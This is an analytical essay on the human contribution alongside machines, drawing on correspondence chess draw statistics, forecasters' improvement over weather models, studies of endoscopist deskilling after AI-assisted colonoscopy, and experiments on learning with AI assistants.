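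Correspondence chess has a longer record. Players get 50 days for every ten moves, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, the programs that search for good moves. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the ICCF's fifth world championship with a score of +12, meaning 12 more wins than losses. Edwards himself scored +9 at a North American event in 1996, when the engines on sale were too weak to make much difference. He then won the 32nd world championship, played from 2020 to 2022, with 14 draws and just two wins, one of which came from a clerical error.

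A forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, counts 119 draws in the 136 games of the 32nd correspondence chess world championship final. One player lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't drawn. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or about 97%. A discussion from January 2021, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, gives a draw rate above 95% among the strongest players, over more than 14,000 games. One participant saw no rise in draws among players rated below about 1,800, and another suggested that many of them don't use engines.

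These figures come from forums, but other people can check them because they are counts of games. Whether a person still contributes anything to those games is so far a matter of opinion, even among the players. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, players following the next championship in November 2023 had counted 55 draws and expected wins only if somebody copied a move wrongly or withdrew. A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* considers correspondence chess unnecessary because engines can play each other without people. Fischer, however, argues in *A 30 month tournament* that the continuing success of the same players proves they do more than copy engines. Their success suggests that something about them matters, but it could as easily be expensive hardware or patience as insight into chess. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which features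 the American player Wolff Morrow, describes research into openings as joint work by people and engines.

Edwards gives the most specific account of what a person could add. In one of his older games, engines ranked castling highest because it kept an extra pawn. But the resulting ending was a draw, since the opponent could block the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending he could win, though the engines could not search far enough ahead to show this. In 2017 he found a bishop move that seemed at first to lose a piece, and he used an engine to confirm that it worked. He calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after that game ended, Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

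In the 2020 final he tried to use the same advantage against Sergey Osipov. He chose an opening that fixed the pawns, so that he could manoeuvre for a long time, and made a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns to advance. After more than 40 moves he was halfway through it. He believed he could force the next advance, but not within the fifty-move limit, so he tried something else, and the game was drawn on move 119. The plan may have been sound, but we can't tell from this game.

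So many draws make it very hard to measure anyone's contribution. Suppose a player's own ideas double the chance of winning a game from 1.5% to 3%. Over the 16 games of a final, that adds about a quarter of a win on average, which is too little to distinguish from luck. People may therefore still be adding something when the draw rate is high, but whatever they add hardly changes the results.

The ICCF has started looking for ways to make results more informative. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, Jef Kaan mentions an experimental tournament with imposed openings, as in engine contests. Readers of ChessBase discuss a scoring system that splits the points of a drawn game 3–1 if one side has more material at the end. Openings that put one side close to losing would also allow a better test of the human contribution. A person with an engine could play against the same engine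 on the same hardware, with each side playing both colours.

Edwards has become less confident. When he checked his old games with recent engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he advises players to give up favourite openings that engines rate as inferior, and to look for fixed pawn structures even if the engine rates the position as exactly equal. The person now chooses the type of position in which the engine's evaluation might be incomplete, instead of competing with it over individual moves.

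### Forecasters and weather models

Meteorologists have worked with computer forecasts since the 1960s. A weather model uses current observations to calculate how the atmosphere will change, and a forecaster then decides whether to alter the result. Forecasters have become more accurate largely because the models have improved, so the useful measure of their contribution is how much they improve on the model's forecast.

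Novak, Bailey and colleagues measured this at the US Weather Prediction Center, where they worked, using forecasts of at least an inch of rain over the coming 24 hours. Over two decades, the centre's forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40%. Unlike the correspondence players, the forecasters kept their lead as the models got better.

Forecasters improved on both models' temperature forecasts, but they added most in bad weather. Herbst (2022) reports that people may not beat the models on an ordinary sunny day, and quotes Novak as saying that forecasters can often add value "in the bigger events". This makes sense because a forecaster who has watched a model handle many storms can learn where it tends to go wrong, while on a calm day there is little to correct.

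However, these comparisons are with the raw output of single models. Programs, like forecasters, can use several models and account for their usual errors. Huntemann (2015) describes how statistical programs that correct model output have also improved over the decades. Mass (2018) describes DICast, which private firms use to combine many models and observations, correct their biases and give more weight to those with the best records. The firms' forecasters supervise it and step in when necessary. Beating one raw model by 20% doesn't show that a forecaster would beat such a system.

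Novak and colleagues' figures end in 2013, before meteorologists adopted AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather. The figures therefore can't show what forecasters add to these newer models. Forecasters seem most likely to keep an advantage in extreme storms, because the records contain few examples for a model to learn from. But forecasters also see few such storms, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions their intuition about them shouldn't be very reliable either.

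### Finding growths after the program is switched off

A person who steps in only when the machine fails rarely practices the skills needed to take over, and may be unable to help if those skills fade. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopies in which a program marks possible adenomas for the doctor.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used the program on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the program. The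 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the program arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the program become less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment, people moved their eyes less over the screen when a program marked growths for them.

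But the study was observational, and other things changed that winter besides the program. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, and the study has no record of how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths.

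The results with the program switched on also raise doubts. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% when they had worked unaided a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same program had increased detection by about a fifth, which would have raised the rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had become worse even with the program's help, or the patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such programs because doctors in the comparison groups were deskilled. But programs also tend to help less in routine practice than in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that endoscopists at her hospital found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with a program and 41.8% without one.

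Zhou also points out that it isn't clear whether all the patients examined without the program had been randomly assigned to that group, and that the detection rates were low by American standards. The decline was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's decline could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates had been unusually high by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

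### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had an AI program, while they used one, and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

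| Endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their detection rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but mainly because the doctors with the lowest rates did few of the later examinations. The difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The program didn't measurably help the experienced endoscopists, and they showed no measurable loss of skill afterwards. Six of the 13 did worse after the program than before it, five did better and two stayed the same.

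This contradicts the Polish study less than it seems to. The Norwegian result for experienced endoscopists is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and a doctor who had become less attentive might miss mainly those. The Polish doctors also switched between working with and without the program, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using the program.

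A Japanese hospital provides some evidence against that explanation. It installed a program in half of its examination rooms, and its endoscopists worked in both kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, compares 4,712 matched patients and finds no decline in the rooms without the program. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved there. Switching between rooms doesn't seem to have harmed their skills, although they may have improved over three years for other reasons. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences between patients probably affected some of their results, and say that studies of deskilling vary too much for firm conclusions.

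Much larger studies are possible. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, 42 with an AI program and 97 without one. With the program, endoscopists at every skill level found more adenomas. That result is about assisted work, but researchers could measure unaided skill in the same way if the hospitals switched the program off for a few weeks.

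### Learning less in the first place

Experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence of harm, but they usually involve people who are still learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 354 people to work on fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had started with the assistant did worse and gave up more easily.

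Fractions get easier with practice, and the group without AI had practised more, so part of the difference is probably because the AI group learned less, rather than because it lost skill. Suddenly losing the AI may also have annoyed people. An endoscopist with 28 years of experience is in a different position from someone who has spent a few minutes on fractions.

How much people think for themselves seems to matter more than whether they use AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. People who found the puzzles difficult may have asked more, so this comparison alone doesn't show that asking for help made them do worse.

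*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) collects several randomised experiments that tried different designs. Bastani and others (2025) found that unrestricted AI help improved high-school pupils' results in mathematics practice but lowered their later results without it. An AI tutor that guided pupils step by step largely avoided this. Buçinca and others (2025) found that people recommending exercises did better on their own afterwards if the AI had given contrastive explanations, which say why one option is better than another, than if it had given reasons only for its own choice. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, though the effect seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Karny and others (2024) found neither a loss of skill nor any learning.

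These designs protect learning over minutes or weeks, but they may do little for an expert who no longer gets any practice. For colonoscopy, the obvious measure is to have doctors do some examinations without the program and track the results, which also gives early warning if detection falls. However, if the program works, doctors will miss some growths in those examinations that it would have caught.

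### Where the human part went

As machines have improved, the work left to people has differed by field. In chess, people have almost no visible effect on results once both sides have good engines, so their work has moved to choosing openings and structures. Forecasters have mostly moved to supervising programs and correcting them in severe weather. Endoscopists still carry out the examination. In mathematics, Alpöge chose the approach before Claude outpaced him, and other people then had to check the statement and explain the proof.

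People keep unusually few advantages over machines in chess, because the board shows everything that matters, the rules fix the aim, and a program can play against itself as often as its developers like. These conditions don't all hold in other fields. A weather model has to learn from storms that happened, and a radiologist may know things about the patient that nobody gave the program. Mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth solving, without rules that determine the answer.

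The argument that the human share is temporary doesn't depend on these differences. The formula for combining two estimates implies that as a machine becomes more accurate relative to a person, their errors must overlap less for the person to still help. Deskilling widens the accuracy gap by making the person's errors larger, and people who learn from the machine may come to share its mistakes, which increases the overlap. Moving to another role helps only until a machine can do that too, and AI already wrote much of the explanation of the Riemann proof. Edwards considers correspondence chess the "canary in the coal mine" and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under pressure within a decade.

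This argument is strongest where people and machines estimate the same thing, such as the best move or tomorrow's rain. It applies less to choosing aims, because there is no correct answer against which to measure a person's or a machine's error. Even when there is a correct answer and the machine is much better on average, people can sometimes succeed where it fails. In Go, for example, amateurs can still defend against the ring attack that defeats superhuman programs.

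The economist Filipe Campante argues that machines can make human experts more valuable. AI produces a lot of material that looks expert, and most people can't tell whether it is right, so they have more reason to want someone who can, even if that person also finds it harder than before. Campante and his colleagues tested a similar idea with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones came to trust the news less, including the *Süddeutsche*, but they visited its site more and were more likely to stay subscribers.

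The experiment shows that doubt can increase demand for a trusted source, but the source doesn't have to be a person. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians relied mainly on independent checking programs to find out whether the proof was correct. They needed people to confirm that the formal statement was the right one and to explain why the hypothesis is true. Campante's argument therefore supports a lasting need for people who can state a problem and explain a solution more strongly than it supports a need for people who check the steps in between.
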